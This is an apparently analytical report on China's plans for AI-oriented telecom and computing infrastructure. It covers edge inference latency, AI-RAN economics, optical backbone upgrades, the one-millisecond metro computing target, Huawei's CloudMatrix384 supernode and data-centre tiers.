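1. Capture. The camera takes 30 pictures a second, so the next one is on average 17 milliseconds (ms) away. Compressing it takes another 3 ms.
2. Upload. A 100-kilobyte picture takes 16 ms to send at 50 megabits per second (Mbps), after about 10 ms of waiting for a turn on the radio channel.
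3. Inference. The model finds the child, estimates where the child is heading and compares that with the car's path. This takes perhaps 15 ms on a GPU.
4. Reply. The base station sends the car a short warning, which takes about 10 ms.

The next table compares four places to run the model. Most of the values are assumptions for a network in good condition. Taibo's *China Mobile launches national integrated computing power network technology innovation system* (2026) gives an end-to-end delay of 12 ms for the eight national hubs, which the table uses as the one-way delay to the distant hub.

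| Model runs in | Capture | Upload by radio | Fixed network, both ways | Inference | Warning to car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera | 20 ms | 0 | 0 | 40 ms | 20 ms | 80 ms |
| A base station | 20 ms | 26 ms | 0 | 15 ms | 10 ms | 71 ms |
| A city data centre | 20 ms | 26 ms | 2 ms | 15 ms | 10 ms | 73 ms |
| A distant hub | 20 ms | 26 ms | 24 ms | 15 ms | 10 ms | 95 ms |

The camera avoids the upload but has a slower chip, and its warning still has to go up to the base station and down to the car. The base station gains surprisingly little over the city data centre, because a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels only 2.8 centimetres in 2 ms. Even the distant hub adds only 33 centimetres, while a driver who needs a second to react travels 14 metres.

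The case for running AI at a base station is stronger when networks are busy, because a safety system has to work even in the worst conditions. China Unicom's Beijing branch had to reserve uplink capacity to keep average delay under 30 ms along a race course, according to Developing Telecoms. Local computing also keeps working if a long-distance link fails, and street video stays in the district.

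A sensible design would keep a car's brakes independent of AI in the network. In an example from a paper that GSMA hosts for its 2026 Shanghai congress, the car makes emergency decisions itself within 100 ms, roadside equipment combines data from several cars to warn of dangerous stretches of road, and the cloud plans routes for the whole city. China's first pilots of such "vehicle-road-cloud" systems end this year, and China Mobile has built one that covers all of Wuxi, according to 环球网's April 2026 report on the company. Accident records from the pilot cities would be better evidence of the systems' value than delay figures.

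### Splitting the work between device, edge and cloud

Location matters more when the model is large. Yet, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SLA-Aware Distributed LLM Inference Across Device-RAN-Cloud*, replayed two and a half minutes of video from a robot's camera and sent a model one picture every half second. The model had to answer "forward", "left", "right" or "stop". The researchers ran it on a small computer that a robot could carry, on servers beside a 5G base station's software in Singapore, and in a cloud data centre in Mumbai. These are the results for a compressed version with three billion parameters (the model's internal numbers):

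| Model runs in | Average delay | Answers within 0.5 seconds | Answers within 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device | 5.2 seconds | 0% | 0% |
| The base-station edge | 0.39 seconds | 98.3% | 100% |
| The Mumbai cloud | 0.53 seconds | 18.3% | 100% |

The edge performed clearly better than Mumbai, but Mumbai is almost 4,000 kilometres from Singapore. A network round trip took 84 ms to Mumbai and 20 ms to the edge, so a data centre in Singapore would have removed most of that difference.

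Compression, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision, affected delay even more than distance did. It cut the average delay for a seven-billion-parameter model at the edge from 608 to 402 ms. The compressed model in Mumbai took 513 ms, less than the uncompressed one next to the base station. An operator might therefore gain more from better software than from moving its servers closer, though the experiment didn't test whether the robot's choices were right.

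A device can also do part of the work itself. In a March 2026 white paper, GSMA describes a robot guide dog that brakes and avoids obstacles with its own computer but relies on the network to understand complex scenes and hold conversations. When the uplink is too weak, a device can switch to running most of the AI itself. Another method splits a single model, so that the device runs the first layers and sends the intermediate results to a server, which runs the rest. This avoids sending the original picture, but the intermediate results can be larger than a compressed picture.

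Small and large models can also share work at the edge, as they do in network operations. Suppose the small model in the roadside camera checks every picture in 40 ms, and the camera sends a picture to a large model at the edge only when the small model's confidence is low. The large model takes another 390 ms. If 5 percent of pictures need it, the average delay is about 60 ms, compared with 390 ms if every picture went to the large model. The camera's uploads fall from 24 Mbps to 1.2 Mbps, so a thousand cameras would send 1.2 Gbps instead of 24 Gbps.

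The average does not show that each hard case now takes 430 ms, longer than if the camera had sent the picture straight to the large model. These may well be the dangerous cases. The small model can also be confident but wrong, and then the large model never receives the picture. An operator can measure how often this happens by also sending the large model a random sample of the "easy" pictures.

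### Base stations that detect drones

In task 5 the ministry asks for edge services with "integrated sensing, communications, computing and intelligence". Sensing here means using a base station as a radar. Some of the radio waves it sends out bounce off objects and return:

- The delay gives the distance. A reflection from a drone one kilometre away returns after 6.7 microseconds.
- The change in frequency gives the speed. If a drone flies towards a 4.9-gigahertz base station at 15 metres per second, its reflection returns about 490 hertz higher.
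- The small differences in arrival time between the station's antennas give the direction.

With a signal 100 megahertz wide, the station can separate two objects if their distances from it differ by about 1.5 metres. Buildings, trees, cars and birds also reflect radio waves, so software first filters out reflections from whatever stands still. An AI model can then tell a drone from a bird, for example by the flicker that spinning rotors add to the reflection. The raw signals contain a lot of data, so it makes sense to process them on site and send on only the drone's type and track.

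The "low-altitude economy" is the Chinese policy term for business that uses drones, air taxis and other low-flying aircraft, usually below 1,000 metres. 每日经济新闻 quotes the ministry naming it as one of four uses for edge inference, along with transport, manufacturing and entertainment. A delivery drone needs a radio link for control and video, and the authorities need to find drones that don't report their position. Telecom operators already have masts and power across Chinese cities, so they could sell both radio links and drone detection without building a separate radar network.

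Detecting drones this way is difficult because the strength of a reflection falls with the fourth power of distance, so a drone twice as far away returns one-sixteenth of the signal. Small plastic drones also reflect little. Operators normally point their antennas down towards phones, and time a station spends on sensing may leave less capacity for data. In a promotional newspaper page from January 2026, China Mobile's Qingdao branch described northern China's first large-scale network of this kind and a test that monitored a shipping lane. Useful trial results would include how many drones the stations missed and how many birds they misidentified as drones.

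### Radio and AI on one chip

Outside China, the best-known trials run the radio software and customers' AI on the same GPU, an approach called AI-RAN (RAN stands for radio access network). The AI can take capacity that the radio needs. In *Eunoia* (2026), researchers ran 5G software and a language-model service for robots on one Nvidia server without limits on either. The language model occupied most of the chip, radio processing missed its 3 ms deadline, and the base station stalled after 120 seconds. Both ran stably when software reserved enough of the chip for the radio.

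The researchers prevented the problem by dividing the chip into fixed parts. With 20 AI clients at once and the radio link fully loaded, the base station kept sending data at 198 to 200 Mbps and met its timing targets. But the radio's part of the chip then stays reserved at night, when few people use the network, so the safest arrangement gives up some of the idle capacity that operators hope to sell. The supplier SynaXG says its software can move parts of a GPU between radio and AI work without interrupting service, according to DataCenterNews.

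Live trials are at an early stage. In October 2026, T-Mobile US made what Nvidia calls the first AI-RAN call on a commercial network, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达联手诺基亚推进AI-RAN，T-Mobile完成全球首次商用网络通话* (2026). The Finnish operator Elisa ran voice, mobile data and video analysis on one Nvidia platform in an outdoor test. BT and Deutsche Telekom plan field trials for 2027. The T-Mobile and Elisa trials show that the software works outside a laboratory, but most published figures on power and utilisation come from laboratories, suppliers and economic models.

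AI can improve radio links without GPUs. T-Mobile got almost 10 percent more data out of the same spectrum in trials with Ericsson, according to Fierce Network's *Nokia’s AI-RAN pitch gets reality check in new study*. IEEE ComSoc Techblog reports a 20 percent gain at Virgin Media O2 on existing purpose-built chips.

Chinese suppliers seem to prefer this route. The analyst Earl Lum says in Fierce Network's *Nokia AI-RAN claims are ambitious but analysts are skeptical* that Huawei and ZTE put no GPUs in base stations, and he thinks power consumption is one reason. ZTE sells its own computing board for base stations instead. According to Laoyaoba, in 2025 it also launched a transport-network box that can perform 100 trillion operations per second and runs a DeepSeek model for jobs such as finding bad solder joints. China Mobile's research institute says in 中移智库's *面向5G-A与AI融合驱动的算网智一体化解决方案白皮书*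 (2025) that edge AI is hard to deploy, its resources are hard to coordinate, and it often fits customers' needs poorly.

These trials are difficult to compare. *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (2026) recommends testing complete sites with the same bandwidth, antennas, traffic and AI load, and reporting missed deadlines, the longest delays, power and cost per cell. Vodafone opened a test centre in Málaga in November 2026 to compare GPUs, ordinary processors and purpose-built chips, and its tests could provide some of these measurements.

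### Can operators sell idle computing?

Operators build networks for the busiest hour, which leaves much of the equipment underused at night. Supporters of AI-RAN want to rent out that spare capacity. SoftBank and Nvidia reported a 219 percent profit margin from a 2024 trial in which AI work made up two-thirds of the load. With AI at one-third, the margin fell to 33 percent, according to ABI Research's *SoftBank and NVIDIA Complete AI-RAN Outdoor Trial with Intriguing Results*. The companies also reported 40 percent lower power use than the best traditional system, but did not name that system.

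*A Techno-Economic Framework for Cost Modeling and Revenue Opportunities* (Gemmi, Polese and Melodia, 2026) gives a more transparent estimate, based on a model of a dense network in Milan. A GPU server costs $45,000 and draws 1,200 watts, while an ordinary server with a radio accelerator costs about $6,600 and draws 300 watts. With three small cells for every large one, the GPU server handles about four times as much radio work, which narrows the cost gap. The GPU network costs $1.58 million, against $0.95 million for the ordinary one. With large cells alone, both servers handle the same load, so the GPU server costs more and uses more power without adding radio capacity.

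Whether AI customers would cover the extra $0.62 million depends on how fast the price of AI output falls. If it fell only as fast as efficiency improved, operators would earn back 6.7 times the extra investment over ten years, or 8.2 times if they built the network for its year-ten traffic from the start. If it fell twice as fast as efficiency improved, they would recover only about half of the extra investment. That is a real risk for equipment that stays in place for ten years, because data centres will have newer chips by then.

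The other big uncertainty is how busy the servers would be. On these assumptions, a fully occupied GPU server produces about 870 tokens a second and earns $66 a day. It costs about $17,700 more than ordinary servers with the same radio capacity, so it would earn back the difference in nine months, not counting electricity. At 10 percent use, payback would take more than seven years.

A single base station would be unlikely to use even 10 percent of a server's capacity. If 40 percent of the 280 or so people per 5G base station in China each sent 14.4 requests a day, as in the Milan model, they would use about 2 percent. A server in a local exchange shared by 20 base stations would average about 40 percent and add perhaps a millisecond or two of delay. Gemmi and colleagues expect demand to grow sixteenfold a year, which would fill the server at a single base station within two years. But that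 growth is also a reason to wait and buy a cheaper server later.

Nokia, the main equipment maker behind the GPU approach, doesn't recommend it everywhere. A study that Nokia commissioned found that about 20 percent of sites carry 60 to 70 percent of traffic, and recommended GPUs only where the economics justify them, Fierce Network reported. Udayan Mukherjee, a Nokia technology chief, admitted that "nothing really happened" after earlier hopes for edge computing. Orange's technology chief, Bruno Zerbib, warned in November of a "risky architecture change" with no benefit today, according to IEEE ComSoc Techblog. An executive at Intel, which sells a competing product, said in Fierce Network's *MWC* (2025) that radio sites lack the power for GPUs.

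Task 5 of the ministry's guidelines, as published in 每日经济新闻, asks operators to "explore" inference at the edge according to the needs of each use, which leaves them room to be selective. It covers optical, IP and industrial networks as well as mobile ones. A factory with hundreds of cameras could keep a local server busy all day, and a local exchange could combine the demand of a whole district, but most individual base stations could do neither.

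## Optical links and the one-millisecond target

Edge servers can't hold every model, so most AI requests will still travel to a data centre. Task 7 of the guidelines covers the optical links that carry these requests, and task 9 covers leased lines and faster uploads for customers. 蔡 (2026) reports in *中国工信部：到2028年城域算力1毫秒时延圈覆盖率不低于75%* that the ministry wants 400 and 800 Gbps systems on the backbone, 400 Gbps or more within cities, and access to computing within milliseconds. The special action on intelligent-computing networks covers the much shorter links between AI chips in a cluster.

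### 400 and 800 Gbps between cities

A long-distance fibre carries dozens of colours of light, each a separate channel. In each channel, a laser produces a steady wave and a modulator shifts the wave's phase (the position of its peaks). The long-distance version of 400 Gbps commonly uses four phases, so each shift encodes two bits. It also sends two waves that vibrate at right angles to each other, which doubles this to four bits at a time. At about 130 billion shifts a second, the channel carries roughly 520 Gbps, which leaves about 400 Gbps for data after error correction.

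Engineers can double this by shifting the wave twice as often, which needs faster electronics and a wider slice of the spectrum. They can also use 16 combinations of phase and brightness instead of four phases. The 16 combinations are harder for a receiver to tell apart, and the amplifiers that boost the light about every 80 kilometres each add a little noise, so the signal becomes unreadable after a shorter distance. Operators will therefore probably use 800 Gbps first on shorter routes.

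Huawei's *全系列400G/800G解决方案*, a product brochure, describes a national backbone with more than 190,000 kilometres of links. Each line has 80 channels of 400 Gbps, for a total of 32 terabits per second, up from 8 terabits. Most of the gain came from using 12 terahertz of spectrum, about three times as much as older 80-channel systems used. Moving to 800 Gbps might not double what a fibre carries, because if each channel takes up twice the spectrum, only half as many fit. The operator would still save money and power by running half as many lasers and receivers.

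In older equipment, a receiver at each junction between fibres turns the light into electrical signals, a switch sorts them, and a laser sends them on as light. An all-optical cross-connect steers each colour directly from one fibre to another, which saves power and perhaps 50 microseconds per junction. On a 2,000-kilometre route with ten junctions, that adds up to half a millisecond, which few users would notice. Within a city, the saving over four junctions would be a fifth of a one-millisecond budget.

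However, an optical switch moves a whole channel and can't separate one customer's 1 Gbps from the rest, so operators still need electrical equipment where smaller flows join or leave. Lin (2025) reported in *Superfast Computing Planned for Urban AI* (Science and Technology Daily) that a city-level campaign MIIT launched in 2025 aims for at least half of key network nodes to have all-optical cross-connects by 2027.

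### Capacity and delay

A higher-capacity link delivers a large file sooner, but it doesn't make light travel faster. Light takes about 4.9 microseconds to travel each kilometre of fibre, so a signal takes 9.8 milliseconds to cover 2,000 kilometres and another 9.8 to return. The table compares sending a 10-terabyte data set with sending a two-kilobyte chatbot question over a route of that length.

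| Link speed | Time to send 10 terabytes | Time to send 2 kilobytes | Round trip of the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbps | 2 hours 13 minutes | 1.6 microseconds | 19.6 ms |
| 400 Gbps | 200 seconds | 0.04 microseconds | 19.6 ms |
| 800 Gbps | 100 seconds | 0.02 microseconds | 19.6 ms |

For the data set, only the link speed matters. For the question, only the distance does.

Cable routes are longer than the straight line between two cities because they follow roads and railways and pass through other cities. MIIT's 2023 *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* set a target of no more than 1.5 times the theoretical delay for links between national hubs. For two hubs 2,000 kilometres apart, that allows a round trip of about 29 ms.

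Distance can also waste capacity. At 400 Gbps with a 20 ms round trip, a sender transmits about a gigabyte before it can detect a lost packet. The protocols that AI clusters use often resend everything sent after a lost packet, so a few losses can badly slow a fast link. This is why the 2025 campaign includes pilots of "lossless" transmission, in which equipment slows the sender before a queue overflows.

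### Can the east use western computing in real time?

Pan Helin, the economist on MIIT's expert committee, told 每日经济新闻 in June that AI applications needing real-time computing have to use expensive computing in the east. He said the east will be able to use real-time computing from the west once operators upgrade the network. This would speed up East Data, West Computing, the national project to serve eastern demand from western data centres. China Policy also presents faster long-distance links as a way to tackle the project's latency problem.

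Pan is right about many uses, but most of them were already possible without the upgrade. The upgrade doesn't make light travel faster, and a chatbot for users in Shanghai could already run in the west with a network delay of 20 to 30 ms. New links mainly let more people do this at once, at a lower cost per bit. They reduce delay only when it has a cause other than distance, such as a detour, a chain of electrical switches or a queue. A congested link can delay data by tens of milliseconds, and extra capacity fixes that.

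The table applies a round trip of 20 to 30 ms to several uses. The tolerances are rough and must also cover the AI's computing time.

| Use | Delay it can tolerate | With computing in the west |
|---|---|---|
| Training, film rendering, overnight analysis | Minutes or hours | Works |
| Chatbot | About a second before the first word | Works |
| Spoken conversation with an AI | A few hundred ms | Works if the model answers quickly |
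| Agent that calls a model 50 times in a row | Several seconds or more | Works, with 1 to 1.5 seconds added |
| Game streamed from a data centre | Under about 100 ms | Works for most games, poorly for the fastest |
| Motion control of a machine | 1 to 10 ms | Fails |

An agent can also slow down if its model and data are far apart. Suppose the agent runs in the west and makes 1,000 small queries, one after another, to a company database in the east. The network alone would add 20 to 30 seconds. The company could avoid this delay by copying the database to the west or running that part of the job near the database.

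No upgrade can make the last row meet the one-millisecond target. A robot arm moving at two metres per second travels four centimetres in 20 ms. A controller that has to react within 1 ms can be at most 102 kilometres of fibre away, even if it computes instantly.

China Mobile's Chongqing subsidiary brings in computing from Xinjiang, more than 1,500 kilometres away. 中华网 credits its network with supporting both the training of driving models for the carmaker Changan and a control platform in Changan's workshop. Training can use servers in Xinjiang without difficulty, but the round trip takes at least 15 ms, so fast machine control must run on computers in or near the factory.

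### How far one millisecond reaches

Light covers about 204 kilometres of fibre in one millisecond. If the millisecond has to include the return journey, the data centre can be at most about 102 kilometres away. Equipment delays and indirect routes reduce both distances. The next table assumes 0.2 ms of equipment delay in each direction and a cable route 1.5 times as long as the straight line.

| Distance to the data centre | 1 ms one way | 1 ms there and back |
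|---|---|---|
| Fibre, with no other delay | 204 km | 102 km |
| Fibre, after equipment delay | 163 km | 61 km |
| Straight line, after the indirect route | 109 km | 41 km |

One data centre could therefore serve a circle of about 37,000 square kilometres if the limit applies one way, but only about 5,000 if it applies to the round trip. On the one-way reading, a single well-placed data centre could cover all of Shanghai, which has an area of about 6,300 square kilometres, and the target would be modest for most Chinese cities.

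### What the target measures

The one-way reading is probably correct. The 2025 campaign, whose Chinese name means roughly "using computing within milliseconds", has two related goals, according to Lin:

- Medium-sized and larger computing centres in the same metropolitan area should have a one-way delay of less than 1 ms between them at the optical layer.
- At least 70 percent of urban areas should have a delay of 1 ms between access points and computing centres.

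The figure in the first goal covers only the optical layer, the equipment that carries and switches light, so it excludes routers, servers and the customer's own connection. Lin specifies neither a direction nor a layer when describing the second goal, the earlier version of the 75 percent target.

Local reports suggest that officials measure the delay one way there too. Chongqing's example of success under the campaign is a laboratory with a one-way delay of less than 1 ms to a computing centre. According to 吴 (2026), *看1ms城市算网如何实现“毫秒用算”*, Jiangsu says it has basically achieved 1 ms within its cities and 3 ms across the province. Xuzhou and Suzhou, at opposite ends of Jiangsu, are about 460 kilometres apart, so light in fibre needs at least 4.5 ms for a round trip. If the 3 ms figure covers the whole province, it must be one-way.

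It is less clear what the 75 percent is a percentage of. The ministry's "coverage rate" has no stated denominator, and China Policy's "urban areas" is only one of the readings in use:

- Xinhua's Russian service wrote of 75 percent of the territory in urban areas.
- Yicai Global (2026) wrote of 75 percent of China's metropolitan areas, which could mean three cities out of four.
- Hangzhou counts people. Its circle covers 20 million, according to 环球网, though the city has fewer than 13 million residents. The circle must therefore extend beyond the city limits, or the count must include people who don't live there.

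Coverage is most often read as a share of the land area within cities, which matches Lin's account of the 70 percent goal. The choice of measure matters because in a city whose people and data centres are concentrated in the middle, coverage might extend to 90 percent of residents but only half of the land.

### Coverage in 2026

There seems to be no public figure for national coverage, so we cannot tell how far China is from 75 percent. The provinces that have reported results, including Jiangsu, are among the richest. According to an official account in 环球网, Zhejiang has basically completed the circles in its cities that have computing centres. This leaves out cities without computing centres, where coverage would be hardest to achieve. The new target is only five percentage points above the campaign's, so the ministry seems to expect a steady extension of work already under way.

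Jiangsu's best-documented circle covers Suzhou, Wuxi and Changzhou, with a China Mobile data centre at Mashan in Wuxi. Suzhou is about 50 kilometres from Mashan in a straight line, and a signal would take 0.37 ms one way over a cable route 50% longer. Even the round trip would take only 0.74 ms before equipment delay. In a dense region, signal travel time is therefore less of an obstacle than installing optical equipment in enough local exchanges and connecting it directly to the computing centres, without a detour through a distant router.

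Someone using a phone inside the circle won't get an answer in 1 ms, because the radio link alone can add about 10 ms and the model usually needs far longer. The target also doesn't require the computing centre to have free capacity or the right kind of chips, so a district could count as covered even if every nearby server is full.

The Jiangsu report opens with a driverless delivery company in Suzhou, which receives camera images and laser scans from more than 30,000 vehicles in over 300 cities. A manager there told 吴 that remote intervention needs millisecond processing in extreme cases. China Mobile's one-millisecond network in Suzhou does little to help with this, because most of the vehicles are far from the city and all rely on radio links while moving. For a vehicle 1,000 kilometres away, light takes 9.8 ms just to make the round trip through optical fibre. The network is useful for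 the company's other work, such as training driving models, dispatching vehicles and storing data.

Links of 1 ms are most valuable between machines in different buildings. A bank that keeps two live copies of its accounts may have to wait for the second copy to confirm each change. If one payment requires 20 confirmations in a row, a 2 ms round trip adds 40 ms, while a 30 ms round trip adds 600 ms. *算力城域网白皮书（2025 版）* (2025), a white paper on metropolitan networks for computing, describes customers who rent chips but don't want their data stored on the provider's disks. The chips read the data from the customer's own storage during training, and would stand idle if that link were slow or unreliable.

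### Leased lines for large transfers

Companies that train models often have more data than their connections can handle. According to the white paper, a single transfer can reach hundreds of terabytes, and many organisations in research, transport, film and health care still post hard disks to the computing centre. Disks can break or get lost on the way, but posting them is surprisingly fast. A courier who delivers 100 terabytes in two days moves data at an average of 4.6 Gbps.

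An ordinary 100 Mbps business line would take 93 days to send the same data. A 10 Gbps line would take 22 hours, but few companies would pay for one to send a single such data set a month, because it would sit idle 97 percent of the time.

In task 9, the ministry responds with a wider choice of leased lines that operators can set up quickly and adjust as needed. An optical leased line reserves a fixed share of a channel for one customer, so that customer's data doesn't queue behind anyone else's. If the operator can open a 10 Gbps line for one day and then give the capacity to another customer, the price can fall sharply. The 2025 campaign includes pilots of this task-based scheduling.

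The savings depend on customers wanting the capacity at different times. They also depend on the last stretch of fibre to the customer's building, because software can't open a 10 Gbps line where the equipment supports only 1 Gbps.

### Why agents and robots need more upload capacity

Operators built their access networks mainly for people watching videos and loading web pages, who receive much more data than they send. A robot that relies on a model in the network does the opposite. It might send 24 Mbps of video, like the roadside camera in the earlier example, and receive only short instructions.

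Agents vary more in how much they need to upload. One that works with text uploads very little, since 10,000 words of English take up about 60 kilobytes. One that examines 500 megabytes of drawings or recordings would spend more than two minutes uploading them at 30 Mbps, but only four seconds at 1,000 Mbps. The ministry gives agents as a reason for faster uploads, but the case is strong mainly for those that handle images, sound and video.

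Uploads on 5G are slow for two reasons. A phone transmits at about a fifth of a watt, roughly a thousandth of the power of a large base station. In China's main 5G bands, uploads and downloads also take turns on the same frequencies, and operators typically give downloads 70 to 80 percent of the time.

5G-A helps by letting a device send on several frequency bands at once, including lower bands whose signals travel further, and by reserving more time for uploads where customers need it. Peak upload speeds can reach about 1 Gbps in good conditions, but all devices in a cell share that capacity. A cell that can receive 250 Mbps has room for about ten robots sending 24 Mbps each, while one that can receive 1 Gbps has room for about 40.

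Operators had launched 5G-A in more than 300 cities by November 2025, according to *5G-A规模商用有序推进 覆盖超300个城市* (王 and 孙, 2025). 5G-A is a collection of features, and an operator can install some without the others, so some of these cities may not have fast uploads. The ministry's wording reflects this by asking for 5G-A networks that support large uplink capacity.

Homes and small offices usually share a fibre from the exchange, which a splitter divides among perhaps 32 or 64 customers, who take turns sending data. Current 10G-PON systems give each group up to 10 Gbps, and their successor, 50G-PON, gives up to 50 Gbps. Shenzhen planned pilots in 2025 with at least 5 Gbps down and 1 Gbps up for each user, according to 深圳市工业和信息化局's *深圳市极速宽带先锋城市2025年行动计划*. 环球网 reported that Zhejiang has 1.6 million 10G-PON ports and has tried 50G-PON in all 11 of its cities.

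Chinese home broadband plans commonly offer 1,000 Mbps for downloads and less than a tenth of that for uploads, a limit that operators set in software. The ministry asks operators to allocate more upload bandwidth on fibre, and they could do part of this without new equipment by changing settings and prices. They have reasons to hesitate, because they charge businesses much more for fast uploads, and some households resell spare upload capacity to video companies.

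### Supernodes

The shortest links in the plan connect AI chips. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers spread it over many, and the chips exchange results while producing every token. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, has about 60 layers. In nearly every layer, it sends each token to a few of 256 specialised parts called experts, then gathers their results. If the experts are on different chips, each of these layers requires two exchanges, or about 120 per token.

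A delay of 2 microseconds per exchange adds 0.24 ms to each token, and 20 microseconds adds 2.4 ms. If the chips were in two buildings connected by 100 kilometres of fibre, the delay would be about 59 ms per token. An operator can therefore place a whole data centre across the city from its users, but should keep the chips that share one model close together.

In a supernode, data moves between AI chips through switching chips, which read the address on each piece of data and forward it. A switching chip with a capacity of 51.2 terabits per second can serve 128 ports at 400 gigabits per second each. Connecting several hundred AI chips takes many such switches, often in two layers. American companies, chiefly Broadcom and Nvidia, make the best-known high-end switching chips, which is probably why MIIT included switching chips in the special action.

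The same action calls for trials of networks that mix electrical and optical switches. An optical switch inside a data centre might use tiny mirrors to connect one fibre to another. It uses little power because it doesn't convert the light into electrical signals, but changing the connections can take milliseconds. It suits groups of chips that exchange large amounts of data over the same connections for hours, as in training. Electrical switches are better when each piece of data may have a different destination.

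### Co-packaged optics

At current speeds, signals in copper wires fade within a metre or two, so a supernode that fills several cabinets needs optical links. Most data centres use pluggable modules, small boxes at the front of a switch that turn electrical signals into light. The electrical signal loses strength as it crosses the circuit board from the switching chip to the module, and both ends use power to restore it.

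Shortly before the ministry published the guidelines, 中国电子报 reported on alternatives to pluggable modules shown at a semiconductor exhibition. An executive at the chip company 增芯科技 told the newspaper that pluggable modules have high losses, use a lot of power, and are of a size that limits the number of ports on a switch. According to the article, GPUs spend most of their time waiting for data if links are too slow.

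Co-packaged optics puts the part that produces the light signals in the same package as the switching chip, so the electrical signal travels a few centimetres or less. But this packaging makes repairs harder. A technician can replace a faulty pluggable module in a minute, while a fault inside the package may require a new switch. Some designs reduce this risk by keeping the laser, the part most likely to fail, outside the package.

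Near-packaged optics (NPO) is a compromise that places the optical part beside the chip on the circuit board, where a technician can still replace it. Tencent Cloud expected to deploy supernodes with NPO in the fourth quarter of 2026 and called for common standards in China and abroad, according to the investor site Webull.

### Many weaker chips in place of fewer strong ones

Supernodes matter more to China than to the United States because American export controls restrict China's access to the best AI chips and to the machines for making them. Huawei's Ascend 910C performs less than a third as many operations per second as each Nvidia chip in the GB200 NVL72, a 72-chip system of the same period. Huawei compensates by linking more chips, and its CloudMatrix384 supernode connects 384 Ascend chips across 16 cabinets. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in 2025 that the supernode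 could perform about 300 thousand trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, compared with 180 thousand trillion for Nvidia's system.

Adding chips helps only if they spend little time waiting for one another. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo et al., 2025) reports measurements from the real system. Sending data to a chip in another server, rather than one in the same server, reduced bandwidth by less than 3 percent and added less than a microsecond of delay. To generate text with DeepSeek-R1, the researchers used 160 chips, each made of two processors, and placed one expert on each processor.

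| Limit on time per token | Requests each chip handled at once | Tokens per second from each chip |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 96 | 1,943 |
| 15 ms | 8 | 538 |

Making answers arrive three times as fast cut output by almost three-quarters, because each chip had to handle far fewer requests at once. At 50 ms per token, a 400-token answer takes 20 seconds, so a user would hardly notice whether the data centre was 1 ms or 20 ms away.

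Zuo and colleagues calculated that CloudMatrix384 produced more tokens per unit of computing power than Nvidia's H100 and H800 did in published results. The researchers included Huawei staff and compared the system with Nvidia's older generation, so the paper doesn't show that CloudMatrix384 beats the NVL72. But it is good evidence that several hundred Chinese chips can work together on one model without losing much performance to communication.

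The system's drawback is its power use, which SemiAnalysis put at about 560 kilowatts, nearly four times that of the NVL72 and 2.3 times as much per operation. SemiAnalysis also counted 6,912 optical modules. If each used 8 watts, together they would draw about 55 kilowatts, a tenth of the total. The modules' power use is one reason China is interested in co-packaged optics.

Chinese buyers may not mind the extra power very much. Running the system at 560 kilowatts for a full year would use 4.9 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost about 2 million yuan at 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour. That is between 3 and 4 percent of the system's price, which the Financial Times reported as about $8 million. Chinese factories' chip output is a tighter limit, since this approach needs several times as many chips.

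In September 2025 Huawei announced a far larger system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, for the fourth quarter of 2026. It is designed to have 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips in 160 cabinets and deliver 8 EFLOPS at 8-bit precision. Baidu announced supernodes of 256 and 512 of its own chips for 2026. These are design figures, and the systems may not keep the low communication losses that Zuo and colleagues measured on 384 chips.

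Larger systems also have more frequent failures. If each chip and its links fail once in five years on average, a 384-chip system has a failure about every five days. An 8,192-chip system has four or five a day, so its software has to move work away from a failed part without stopping the whole job.

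## Data centres and the national computing network

The optical links lead to data centres, which Task 8 of the guidelines would arrange in three tiers: hub, region and edge. The sector's five-year plan has the same tiers and would join them into a national computing network, so that a company in one province could run its work on idle chips in another.

### What each tier does best

| Tier | Typical site | Work that suits it | Main drawback |
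|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | A group of very large data centres where land and power are cheap | Training large models, and other jobs that can wait | Often far from users |
| Region | A data centre in or near a big city | Inference for large numbers of people, and adapting models to a company's own data | Land and power cost more |
| Edge | One server or a few cabinets in a telephone exchange, factory or hospital | Answers needed within milliseconds, and data that must stay on site | Little capacity, which often stands idle |

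Suppose a group of hospitals wants AI to read scans. A developer trains the basic model at a hub, which might take 10,000 chips a month. A regional data centre then adapts the model to the hospitals' scans and processes doctors' requests. If a surgeon needs the model to follow a live ultrasound image, the model runs on a server in the hospital.

The five-year plan calls for "orderly" construction of training clusters with 10,000 chips, and with 100,000 or more. It calls for inference sites only where particular uses need them.

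Inference is already a big part of the load. Chinese users and companies processed more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, over 1,000 times as many as two years earlier, according to Xinhua's July 2026 report on the computing network. Generating that many tokens, 1.6 billion a second, would take about 830,000 Huawei chips running continuously at the rate researchers measured for DeepSeek-R1 on Huawei's CloudMatrix384. The real number of chips is probably much lower, because most of the tokens in such counts are usually text that the model reads, which takes less computing than text it writes.

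In practice the tiers overlap. Inner Mongolia is a hub, but China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reports that the network delay from there to Beijing is no more than 5 milliseconds, so the hub can also serve Beijing as a regional centre. Zhengzhou, in Henan, is outside the official hubs, yet Xinhua reports that tens of thousands of Chinese-made chips there run jobs for Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen.

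### East Data, West Computing

The hub tier dates from 2022, when the government launched East Data, West Computing with eight national hub nodes and ten data centre clusters.

| Hub | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei | Zhangjiakou |
| Yangtze River Delta | Wuhu, and a zone where Shanghai meets its neighbouring provinces |
| Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao | Shaoguan |
| Chengdu–Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing |
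| Inner Mongolia | Horinger |
| Guizhou | Gui'an |
| Gansu | Qingyang |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei |

The first four hubs are near large populations. The other four have few local customers but offer land, cool or mild weather, and cheap electricity. Planners first intended them for storage, backups and overnight analysis. ChatGPT appeared nine months after the launch, and local governments and companies began building data centres for AI as well. Hanso (2025) counts 633 large and very large data centres and 60 AI computing centres in 2023.

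Many of the new AI centres opened before they had customers. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese press reports that up to 80 percent of the newly built computing capacity was unused. Reuters reported in July 2025 that data centres were running at 20 to 30 percent of capacity. Some owners had no experience of running AI data centres. Others had built remote sites for training just as demand was moving towards inference, for which customers often prefer nearby sites.

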